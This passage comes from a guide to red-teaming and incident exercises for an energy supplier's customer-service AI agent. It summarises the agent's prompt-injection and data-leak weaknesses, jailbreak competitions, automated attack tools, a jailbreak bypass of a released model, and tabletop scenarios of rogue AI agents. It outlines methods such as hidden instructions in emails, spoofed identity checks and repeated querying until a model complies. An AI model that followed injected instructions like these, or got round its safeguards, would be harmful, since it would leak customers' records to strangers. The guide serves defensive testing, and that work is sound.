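By the end of the two weeks, 12 of the 400 attempts have succeeded, an attack success rate of 3%. No tester got the agent to open a record after an engineer had cut off its access. The engineers read the logs of the 12 successful attempts and find that only three weaknesses account for all of them.

| Weakness | Successes | Severity | Correction | Owner and deadline |
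|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent believes an email containing text that imitates a completed identity check, and opens a stranger's record | 7 | Medium: the filter stopped the contents from leaving | Separate software checks identity, and the records stay locked without its approval | Lead engineer, 14 days |
| A genuine customer asks for the records for her address, and the agent attaches the previous tenant's too; the filter ignores attachments | 4 | High: a stranger's record leaves the company | The filter reads attachments | Security lead, 7 days |
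| The agent replies to everyone copied into an email and repeats the sender's bank details | 1 | Critical: a thief could reach hundreds of customers from the supplier's own address | The agent replies only to the address on file and takes payment details from a fixed template | Head of customer service, 2 days |

The least frequent type of successful attack is the most serious, so a committee that saw only the 3% figure would not know what to fix first. The live agent presumably has the same weaknesses. The supplier should stop it from replying to copied-in addresses the same day, and search its past emails for signs that a thief has already exploited them. If one has, the supplier also has a real security incident to deal with.

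AI developers have no agreed scale for severity, though Anthropic and several partners have drafted one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. This score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if the formula underestimates the danger.

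Because each output is compared with existing tools, its level can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This comparison makes less sense for privacy than for hacking, since a leaked payment history hurts the customer just as much if a thief could have bought it elsewhere. The supplier can borrow the questions about breadth, effort and ease of discovery, but should measure harm to customers instead of comparing outputs with existing tools.

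### Correction and retest

At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and the product teams fix them. This division is sensible because testers often don't know the code well enough to repair it, and they would have a stake in the result if they later tested their own repairs.

Anthropic went through the whole sequence quickly in June 2026. Before the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, the US government, AISI, private firms and internal teams had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a less restricted version of the same model. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.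 Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company first gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, so Anthropic judged the bypass minor. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

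The outside check matters because Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that the problem was small. The new filter, added as a correction, also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A retest that only repeats attacks would miss this, because an agent that refuses every request would pass.

The supplier's testers return a month later, once all three corrections are in place. They repeat each of the 12 successful attacks ten times, because a model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. They also make 180 new attempts to exploit the same weaknesses in other ways. All 300 attempts fail. The supplier also runs a few hundred ordinary requests and finds that customers who write from a new email address now get no reply, so the engineers add a message asking them to log in.

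The retest is good evidence that the corrections work, but its 0% attack success rate is not directly comparable to the 3% found in January. The January attempts covered four forbidden actions and any method that might work, while the retest concentrated on three known weaknesses. Even 300 failed attacks do not show that the true rate is zero, and the retest provides little evidence about weaknesses that nobody found in January. Corrections can also create new weaknesses. When Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 language models for release, it alternated between attacks and repairs for several rounds instead of stopping after one.

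### Tests for every new version

The supplier saves the 12 successful attacks and the best later variations, and reruns them whenever the model, filter or instructions change. Software engineers call this regression testing. It would have caught the failed fix behind September's poor result.

Newer models can be worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from its previous testing periods and began a new wave of attacks with its latest automated attackers (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

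The new wave is necessary because developers train their models to resist known attacks, so a good score on a fixed set may reflect little more than familiarity with those attacks. OpenAI tries to limit this in several ways. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that was not used to produce Astra's training data. Other automated attackers adapt over several messages, and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series. OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt-injection tests that recent models had largely mastered.

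Some of the attacks came from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions on Astra, with safeguards on. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan's estimate of attack success is higher partly because it gives the attacker 15 attempts, while OpenAI's test counts single attacks.

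The supplier can use a simpler version of the same precautions. It should withhold a third of its saved attacks from the engineers who make the fixes, and add new ones after each exercise. Gray Swan planned to keep the ranking from its 2025 competition private for the same reason.

### Who should attack?

The supplier hired outsiders, but it could have used its own staff, a public competition or automated attackers.

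| Testers | Cost | Coverage | Independence | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Salaries, then little for each extra test | Knows the system well but may share its builders' blind spots | Low | Good while the same people stay |
| Outside experts | High per day | Rare skills, for limited hours | Higher, though the client sets the scope and pays the bill | Fair: people and methods change |
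| Public competition | Low per attempt, high to organise | Huge variety, spread unevenly | High if outsiders judge the results | Poor for the crowd, good for the attacks it leaves behind |
| Automated attackers | Computing time and setup | Thousands of variations, mostly on known methods | Depends on who runs them | Best |

Public competitions produce by far the most human attacks for the money. The 2025 competition ran from March 8 to April 6 and covered 22 models in 44 scenarios. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Prizes totalled $171,800, or about ten cents per attempt, not counting computing, staff and judges. Participants got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had listed. Gray Swan kept 4,700 of the attacks as a reusable test, and most of the models it tested broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

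The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was smaller, with 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept succeeding at a steady rate, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. The competition has since become recurring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August.

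But participants in an open competition choose what to attack. A few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the Arena's results, and some models and scenarios got more attention than others. The organisers hid the models' names to reduce this bias. Most companies would also hesitate to invite hundreds of strangers to attack their product. The supplier can still use published results to choose a model and give its testers ideas, because an attack that works on one model can work on others. In the 2025 competition, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses.

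Outside experts are better for slow, specialised work. The AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. A government institute also has less reason to please the developer than a firm that wants another contract.

Automated attackers are cheap enough to run on every version of a model. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), covered 7,826 harmful requests with hundreds of thousands of attempts, far more than five people could type. The institute's tool uses one model to attack another, scores the answers and logs every attempt (Franco, 2026). Microsoft has also automated part of its testing, but still relies on people to decide which harms matter, invent new kinds of attack and judge how a reply would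 affect someone in distress.

In practice, testers combine these methods. When the system refused a request in one session, AISI's testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it complied. A June 2026 system card from Anthropic covers external red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. For the supplier, the best combination is probably outside testers for the fortnight and an in-house engineer who automates the saved attacks. The engineer costs little extra, and without her the outsiders' work would lose much of its value at the next update.

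### Is this kind of testing too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues think that attacking a finished system, as in the exercises described so far, is only a small part of red-teaming. They call attacks on the model "micro-level" red-teaming and want to add a "macro-level" kind, which would question decisions at seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the maintenance stage, for example, a red team might ask whether staff see so many false alarms that they ignore real ones. At retirement, it might ask who still holds copies of the data. A third, "meta" level covers risks that arise when models, people and organisations interact. This work would need lawyers, managers and specialists in the field as well as engineers.

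Good evidence supports their view. One of Microsoft's red-team operations found that a video-processing product used an outdated component that could let a malicious file reach internal systems. Clever prompts alone would not have exposed it. OpenAI's failures before the attack on Hugging Face were partly organisational, and jailbreak tests could not have revealed the organisational problems.

The supplier's testers found that the filter ignores attachments, and the engineers fixed it. A macro-level team would ask why the agent emails customer records at all. If customers had to log in to a website to see their records, a misdirected email would contain only a link, and the filter's weakness would hardly matter.

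Narrow tests are useful because an organisation can repeat them and compare the results. Although CSET worries about testing models in isolation, it accepts that testers have limited time and wants more standardised measurements. It suggests, for example, measuring how much a successful prompt has to change before it works on the next version. There is no similar measurement for whether the supplier should email records. Two thoughtful teams might answer that question differently, and neither answer would show whether the agent had improved since March. Bullwinkel and colleagues see a similar trade-off within technical testing, where fixed benchmarks make models easy to compare but red teams can discover kinds of harm that no benchmark covers yet.

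The proposal from Majumdar and colleagues is so far closer to a list of good questions than to a procedure, and they also admit that it is hard to carry out. Departments would have to work together in ways that many do not, the tools to trace a weakness across a whole system still need to be built, and methods from computer security may not transfer to systems that behave unpredictably.

Narrow tests are still useful for tracking known weaknesses, though the criticism is right about what they leave out. The danger is in treating their results as evidence about risks they don't cover. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They proposed a list of questions to settle when planning a test. Majumdar and colleagues add that red-teaming is only a performance unless someone tracks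 the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes. This applies equally to broad reviews and narrow tests.

The supplier can use a broad review, which includes the lawyer and the head of customer service, to decide what the agent should be allowed to do and which harms to test for. The red team then measures whether the agent keeps to those limits. If the supplier puts customer records behind a login as a result of the review, the next exercise needs a new forbidden action, because an attacker's easiest route may now be to persuade the agent to reset someone else's password.

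## How is a tabletop exercise on an AI incident run?

A tabletop exercise starts from a decision people would have to make in an emergency. The organisers base an observable objective on that decision, build a scenario that forces players to make it, and write injects to keep up the pressure. They assign roles, run the discussion, debrief the players immediately afterwards and write the after-action report. Grance and colleagues advise planning at least one month ahead, or three months for a large exercise, and describe sessions of two to eight hours.

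The energy supplier's red team has attacked its agent, but its managers have never practised handling a leak. The supplier plans a three-hour session in May, based on a scenario in which the agent sends customers' records to strangers.

### Picking a decision

After a leak, the managers would have to decide whether to switch the agent off, whom to tell, what to say in public and when to switch it on again. Three hours is too short to test all of this properly, so the organisers concentrate on the decision to switch the agent off, because each minute of delay could expose another customer and nobody has checked who is allowed to give the order.

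Under HSEEP, an objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Respond effectively to a data leak" would be a poor objective because two observers could watch the same session and disagree about whether the players had met it. The manual gives the example of a city whose staff must send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing of it. The supplier sets a similar objective for its exercise, that within 15 minutes of learning that the agent is still sending records to the wrong people, someone with the authority to do so orders the engineer on call to cut the agent off. An evaluator needs only a clock and a copy of the plan to judge whether the players met this objective.

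The time limit should depend on how much harm a delay would do. In the supplier's scenario, the agent leaks about one customer's record a minute, and the managers decide they could justify at most 15 more leaked records, so the limit is about 15 minutes. This limit covers only the decision, and testing whether the switch works requires a drill.

### Finding a scenario

People writing a scenario for an exercise tend to think of the last emergency they read about. Hazard analysis, which engineers use to find out how a system could become dangerous, can help them consider a wider range of emergencies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) takes a version from industries such as aviation and rail, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and applies it to frontier AI.

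The analyst begins with the losses that people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Next comes a map of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and software. The analyst then takes each control action, such as an order to shut down, and asks how it could cause harm. Someone might fail to give the order, give it when it does damage, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why each of these might happen. For the supplier's shutdown order, the results might be:

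- Nobody cuts the agent off, because each manager assumes that another has done it.
- An engineer cuts it off over a false alarm, and thousands of customers get no answer.
- Someone cuts it off an hour late, because nobody knows who may give the order.
- The agent stays off for a week after the repair, because nobody knows who may approve a restart.

Any of these would make a good tabletop exercise. The supplier chooses the late order and saves the restart for the end of the session.

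Mylius works through the example of a fictional AI company whose research agent might leak its code, and argues that the method can reveal causes that unstructured workshops miss. One example can't show how often it does. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement with hindsight, and it concerns the reliability of online services.

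Hazard analysis requires a fairly clear picture of the system, which governments preparing for AI emergencies often lack. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that these governments shouldn't rely on forecasts either. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. In capability-based planning, which defence planners have long used, a government instead works out what it would need to be able to do across many different futures.

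Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, they vary whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether a person approves the action that does the damage. These three either-or choices give eight combinations, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each. They then ask who would detect the event, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need.

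The supplier can do this on a smaller scale. It could vary whether someone caused the leak on purpose, whether the fault is in the rented model or the supplier's own software, and whether the leak starts during office hours. Combining these three variables would give it eight settings for the same decision.

The pilot covers only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and the researchers rated each one themselves, at most twice. They put little weight on the resulting ranking, and readers should do the same. Their warning about old scenarios is better supported. Of the US government's 15 National Planning Scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and the set continued to shape American planning long after the threats had changed. The supplier should review its eight settings whenever the agent gains a new power, such as issuing refunds.

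### What AI adds

The supplier would face many of the same problems if a clerk had sent the records by mistake, but AI makes some of them harder. Responders may not know whether the model or a person caused the event, and they may depend on an outside developer to find out. Switching the model off can itself cause harm, and nobody can recall any copies that other people have. Players in government exercises have struggled with all of these difficulties.

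RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, by one definition, AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one exercise in the "Day After AGI" series, which began in spring 2025. Each session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen players act as the US president's senior security officials, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

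In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power supply, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help to stop it spreading. They could hardly do both, so they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

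The supplier can order the agent cut off from the records before anyone knows the cause, because that is the right response to both a thief and a faulty update. Whether to call the police depends on the cause.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the systems under threat. They did not know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could shut down only some of them, or how much a shutdown would damage the economy. The supplier's managers face a smaller version of this problem, because some customers are writing to the agent to try to get their electricity reconnected.

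The exercise is better evidence of how informed people reason about such a crisis than of how a real government would act. By RAND's count, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and in one run nine of the twelve were junior analysts. The design also influenced the findings. The scenario hid the attacker's identity, so it is unsurprising that players asked for a faster way to identify attackers. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players that ability in future runs. Seeing whether it changes their decisions would be a much better test than asking them what they want.

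*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in the same series, with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Running ten exercises makes it less likely that one forceful person determined this result, but a scenario about an escaped virus will always make disease surveillance look important.

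*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The sessions took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. A central problem was dependence on the developer, because the officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the state had backed a dangerous product.

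In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government could still put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but this no longer solved the problem. The supplier rents its model, so it has no copies to track down. It has a similar problem with the records, though, because it can stop the agent but can't recall an email that has reached a stranger's inbox.

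The most useful finding for other organisations is that the officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Each government can check its own plans for this gap, though three sessions on one invented crisis can't show how these governments would perform in a real one or whether a threshold would have led to better decisions.

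Some exercises reveal that there is no plan to test. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) session in Washington gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, though this is one person's impression. The supplier is in a better position because it has a written plan that the exercise can prove wrong.

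### Writing the injects

Grance and colleagues recommend a short scenario, because players who get a long one often spend their time looking for flaws in it. The supplier's opening is four sentences long and is read aloud. The facilitator's notes contain the full story, so that answers to players' questions are consistent. In this scenario, the developer updated the model overnight, and the agent began attaching the wrong records in a format that the filter can't read. The lead engineer has confirmed that this could happen even after January's corrections, and she can't be a player because she knows the answer.

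The session runs from 9:00 to noon, with a briefing for the first fifteen minutes. The organisers then send in five timed injects.

| Time | Inject | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | The press officer sees a post from a customer who has received a stranger's payment history from the agent | Treat it as a possible incident and ask the engineer on call to investigate |
| 9:25 | The engineer finds that the agent has sent 40 records to the wrong people since 7:00, and is still sending about one a minute | Order her to cut off its access by 9:40 |
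| 9:32 | The developer confirms an update overnight but says its own tests found no fault. The call centre can handle only a third of the agent's work | Give the order without waiting for the cause, and decide which customers get help first |
| 9:55 | A journalist calls: one of the records belongs to a judge who has received threats | Warn the judge before answering the journalist |
| 10:45 | It is now the next morning. The developer says the fault is fixed. An engineer has found hidden instructions in a customer's email, and somebody has posted twelve records on a forum | Decide who may approve a restart, and on what evidence |

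The hidden instructions are a false lead. They make the managers consider whether an attacker is involved, just as the developer is asking them to believe that the problem is over.

An entry in the full list also records who sends the message, who receives it, how it arrives and which objective it serves. This format comes from HSEEP's larger, operations-based exercises, but it works just as well for a discussion. The same manual describes contingency injects, which the organisers use only if the players fail to do something important. The supplier has prepared one in which the engineer phones to say that she can cut the agent off in a minute and asks who is authorising it.

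The exercise runs in real time until somebody gives the order. RAND's exercise jumps a week between turns, which suits a discussion of national policy but would make a 15-minute target meaningless. The facilitator moves the clock forward only for the last inject. Every document carries the words "exercise only" so that anyone who finds a printout won't mistake the leak for a real one.

### Who should be in the room

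The supplier chooses its players from the people listed in its incident plan: the head of customer service, the security lead, the engineer on call, the call-centre manager, a lawyer and the press officer.

Grance and colleagues recommend that senior managers and operational staff practise separately before practising together, because their responsibilities differ. This makes sense for a large organisation, but the supplier should have both groups practise together from the start, because its most likely weakness is in the coordination between them. The engineer knows how to cut the agent off, and the managers presumably know who may order it. If they practised separately, each group could assume that the other knew the rest.

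The facilitator has to keep confident people from taking over, so the supplier uses a manager from another department who has run its flood exercises. Two evaluators take notes without playing. They should know the plan well and must not help when the players get stuck.

Including someone from the model's developer would also be useful. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held an early exercise of this sort in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 specialists from government and companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, spent four hours working through a simulated attack on an AI system. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, the agency learned whom to contact at each company, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*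 adds that the agency wanted participants to agree on a common vocabulary.

These aims are modest, but an organisation can check a contact list by calling the numbers. CISA did not disclose the scenario, so outsiders can't judge how hard it was. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how the agency then drafted a playbook for working together on AI security incidents and tested it in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Writing the draft before the second exercise was sensible, since a draft gives players something to disagree with. Both exercises took place before the AI-driven attacks of 2026, so they are poor evidence of readiness for those attacks.

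Companies that take part in an exercise can have interests of their own. In April 2026 the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise, with executives from more than a dozen technology and security firms. The Special Competitive Studies Project designed the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which AI agents might help fend off continuous cyberattacks. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that the Army wanted advice on where to invest and planned to begin testing AI agents afterwards.

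The Army can learn from an exercise like this which tools are available and what the firms believe those tools could do. But many of the firms sell such tools, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the Army needs them. Discussion also can't show that the tools work, so the Army's plan to try new ones in its own laboratory, potentially in cycles of 30 to 90 days, is the right next step.

The supplier's developer has thousands of customers and declines to send anyone, so the facilitator plays its support desk, promising only what is in the contract. The managers discover that the contract guarantees a reply within four working hours.

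### Fifty minutes

The order to cut off the agent comes at 10:15, 50 minutes after the engineer's discovery and 35 minutes late. One evaluator's notes show what happened in between:

- 9:27: The head of customer service says that the agent should go off. Everyone agrees, and nobody gives an order.
- 9:34: The security lead asks whether the chief executive has to approve it. The lawyer opens the plan and finds that "the system owner" decides. It does not name the system owner.
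- 9:41: The group decides to wait for the developer to explain the fault.
- 10:05: The facilitator uses the contingency inject. The engineer asks who is authorising the cut-off.
- 10:15: The head of customer service gives the order and accepts responsibility for it.

Evaluators take notes following CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), part of a free package for organisations running their own exercises. They record who made each decision, what it was, what prompted it, how the group reached it and what resulted, including who must act and by when. Under HSEEP, evaluators should observe without attributing remarks to individuals, so that people speak freely. They can do both by recording job titles instead of names.

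Such notes are necessary because observers can miss a bad result when the discussion was good. By 9:30 the supplier's managers had all recognised the danger, and the lawyer had correctly explained when the company must tell the regulator. An observer writing from memory might accurately report that the team quickly saw the need to switch the agent off, but leave out that the agent leaked records for another 45 minutes in the scenario.

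Promises need the same care. At 9:50 the call-centre manager says she could bring in twenty extra people within an hour. In an operations-based exercise, an evaluator could count them as they arrived. In a tabletop exercise, the evaluator can record only that she said it, and the after-action report should list it as an untested claim. If the supplier's plan depends on those twenty people, somebody should test the claim by trying to call them in one evening.

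The 50 minutes is stronger evidence than her promise, because the managers actually took that long to choose someone to give the order. But the response to a real leak could be faster or slower. The engineer might lose patience and cut the agent off without permission, or the managers, who started this exercise in the same room, might need an hour just to find each other.

### The debrief and the report

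The players stop at 11:15 and spend half an hour discussing what went well and what did not, which exercise planners call a hot wash. It has to happen right away, while people remember the reasons for their decisions, because the notes can't capture all of them. The engineer, for example, says she would have cut the agent off at 9:25 if she had been alone, but with her managers present she waited for permission.

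The players then fill in feedback forms, and the facilitator and evaluators compare notes. CISA suggests that each of them name three strengths and three areas for improvement. Over the following days, the evaluators check the players' decisions against the written plan, record every difference and look for its cause.

The evaluators trace the 50-minute delay back in steps. The order was late because nobody knew who could give it. Nobody knew because the plan left the decision to a system owner without naming one. When the supplier wrote the plan, the agent belonged to the IT department, whose director was the owner. The agent moved to customer service a year later, and nobody updated the plan. If the evaluators had stopped at the first step, they might have recommended training the managers to be more decisive, which would not have fixed the plan.

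The after-action report gives the cause and consequence of each finding. Because the order came late, about 35 more customers had their records sent to strangers. The report also records as a strength that the press officer had the judge warned before returning the journalist's call. The players read and correct a draft before they agree on the corrective actions.

- The engineer on call may cut off the agent's access without asking anyone. The head of customer service will change the plan within 14 days.
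- The developer will provide an emergency number that someone answers at any hour. The security lead will negotiate this within 60 days.
- Only the head of customer service and the security lead together may approve a restart, after a test on dummy records. The lawyer will add this to the plan within 14 days.

Giving the engineer this power will probably lead to an unnecessary shutdown at some point. The supplier accepts this because a few hours of slow service does less harm than another 35 leaked records.

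### Six months later

In November the supplier tests the same decision in a different scenario, so that the players can't succeed by remembering the answers from May. This time a thief has hidden instructions in an email, it is Saturday, and nobody can reach the head of customer service. The clock again starts when the players learn that the agent is still leaking records.

The engineer takes 20 minutes to order the agent cut off. Nobody asks who may give the order, but she spends most of that time checking whether the leak is real, because the plan authorizes her to cut the agent off without specifying how much evidence she needs. Officials in RAND Europe's exercises had much the same trouble because they also lacked a threshold. The supplier adds a threshold to its plan, allowing the agent to be cut off after two confirmed cases of a record reaching the wrong person.

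At one record a minute, the improvement from 50 minutes to 20 would spare about 30 customers, though the supplier is still five minutes over its target. Some of the improvement may be due to memory, because four of the six players had taken part in May and knew the outcome would probably depend on the order to switch off. The supplier's next session should use the deputies who cover for these players during holidays.

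## How often should exercises be run?

An organisation repeats an exercise either because something has changed since the last one or because something may have stopped working without anybody noticing. It should therefore define which changes trigger an exercise, whatever the date, and also run exercises on a regular schedule to catch unnoticed failures.

The energy supplier has had both problems. A newer model undid the company's correction to the filter, and its managers no longer knew who could order a shutdown because the only person who knew had left. Her departure was also a change, but few companies would think to test their agent's shutdown procedure because someone had resigned.

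### Tests that follow a change

| What has changed | At the energy supplier | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer releases a new version | Rerun every saved attack before switching over |
| A tool or permission | The agent may now issue refunds | Add a forbidden action for refunds, and have people attack it for several days |
| The users | Small businesses can now write to the agent | Try to pass as a colleague of the account holder |
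| Attack methods | Somebody publishes a way to hide instructions in a photo of an electricity meter | Try it, with variations, within a week |
| A real incident, here or at a similar company | A customer receives a stranger's bill | Repeat the event on a copy of the agent, then try similar ones |
| Staff or suppliers | The agent moves to another department | Ask the people named in the incident plan to talk through a shutdown |

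The size of the test should match the size of the change. The supplier's engineers may reword the agent's instructions every week, and they can't call in five outside testers each time. Rerunning the saved attacks is enough when only the wording changes. Giving the agent the power to issue refunds requires a larger test, because none of the saved attacks was written to steal money through refunds.

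Triggers work only if somebody notices the change. The developer may update the rented model without telling its customers, and criminals may use a new trick for months before anyone publishes it. Ten rewordings of the agent's instructions, each too minor to trigger an exercise, can also add up to instructions that no red team has tested. Scheduled exercises can therefore catch changes that the triggers missed, as well as check for decay.

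### Safeguards that fail silently

Factories have long had this problem. A valve that should close in an emergency may sit unused for years, and if it rusts open, nobody will know until somebody tests it or needs it. Engineers use the term "average probability of failure on demand" (PFD) for the average chance that such a device won't work when needed. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* explains the assumptions behind this measure and how to derive simplified formulas for it.

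The supplier's equivalent of the valve is the switch that cuts the agent off from customer records. Suppose the switch fails at a constant rate of r times a year, and the engineers test it every T years. Right after a test, they know it works. The chance that it has failed t years later is 1 − e^(−rt), which is close to rt as long as rt is small. This chance climbs from zero to about rT just before the next test, almost in a straight line, so on average it is half the maximum:

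share of time broken ≈ rT/2

Averaging the exact curve instead of the straight line gives

share of time broken = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

With r = 0.2, or one failure every five years on average, the results are:

| Time between tests | rT | Approximate share of time broken | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.05 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 10% | 9.4% |
| 3 years | 0.6 | 30% | 25% |

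The approximation is too pessimistic for long intervals because it assumes that a switch that is already broken can fail again. The difference hardly matters when tests are run at least once a year.

If emergencies come at random, the share of time the switch is broken is also the chance that it won't work when somebody needs it. The formula is less reassuring for a safeguard against thieves, who can keep trying until they find it broken.

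The formula's weakest assumption for an AI system is that the rate is constant. Valves rust at a fairly steady pace, but an agent's safeguards are more likely to break when somebody changes the model. The formula better suits the things around the agent, such as passwords that expire, phone numbers that stop working and staff who forget their training. For these, r = 0.2 may even be optimistic.

### When a test misses some failures

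The formula also assumes that every test finds every failure and that somebody repairs each one immediately, but neither is likely. For example, the supplier's engineers normally practise on a copy of the agent, so they would miss a fault that exists only in the live system.

Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, from a company that makes industrial control equipment, gives a formula for such partial tests. If a test finds a share c of the failures, and the rest stay hidden for the L years until somebody replaces the device, then

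share of time broken ≈ c × rT/2 + (1 − c) × rL/2

Suppose the drill on the copy finds 80% of the faults, and the supplier replaces the whole system every five years. With quarterly drills, faults the drill can find leave the switch broken 2% of the time, and faults it can't find add another 10%. The total of 12% is worse than with one complete test a year. Weekly drills barely help, because they reduce only the 2%.

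A better option is to add a yearly test of the live switch that finds every fault. The hidden faults then last at most a year instead of five, so their contribution falls from 10% to 2%, and the total falls to 4%. Neither test achieves this alone, which is a good reason to combine frequent shallow tests with rare thorough ones.

Slow repairs also add to the total time the switch is broken. If the agent stays in service while engineers take two weeks to fix each failure, the switch is broken for another 0.8% of the time, however often they test it. With nightly tests, repairs would account for nearly all the remaining time that detectable faults leave the switch broken.

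Lundteigen and Rausand's course also covers staggered tests, which can improve protection without adding tests. Suppose a stranger's record can leave the supplier only if both the identity check and the filter are broken. Each fails independently with r = 0.2 and has one complete test a year. If both tests fall on the same day, the two safeguards are broken together about 1.3% of the time. Testing them six months apart reduces this to about 0.8%, because one of them has always been tested within the past six months. But staggering does little if a single bad update breaks both at once.

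### Intervals in other industries

Regulators of nuclear plants and airports, and the card companies, have long had to choose intervals for exercises and tests.

| Who must test | Smaller, more frequent | Larger, less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, for accidents | Communications tests every month or year; drills between exercises | Exercise of the emergency plan every 2 years |
| US nuclear plants, for armed attacks | A drill every quarter for each guard with a role in the response | A mock attack every year; an evaluation by the regulator every 3 years |
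| Large US airports | Review of the emergency plan every 12 months | Full-scale exercise every 36 months |
| Businesses that handle card payments | Scan for known weaknesses every 3 months | Penetration test every 12 months |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the nuclear accident rules. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a plant must test its communication lines to the NRC and to nearby state and local governments every month, and those to federal emergency organisations every year. State and local authorities join the exercise held every two years. If that exercise does not test the emergency plan satisfactorily, the NRC can require another one.

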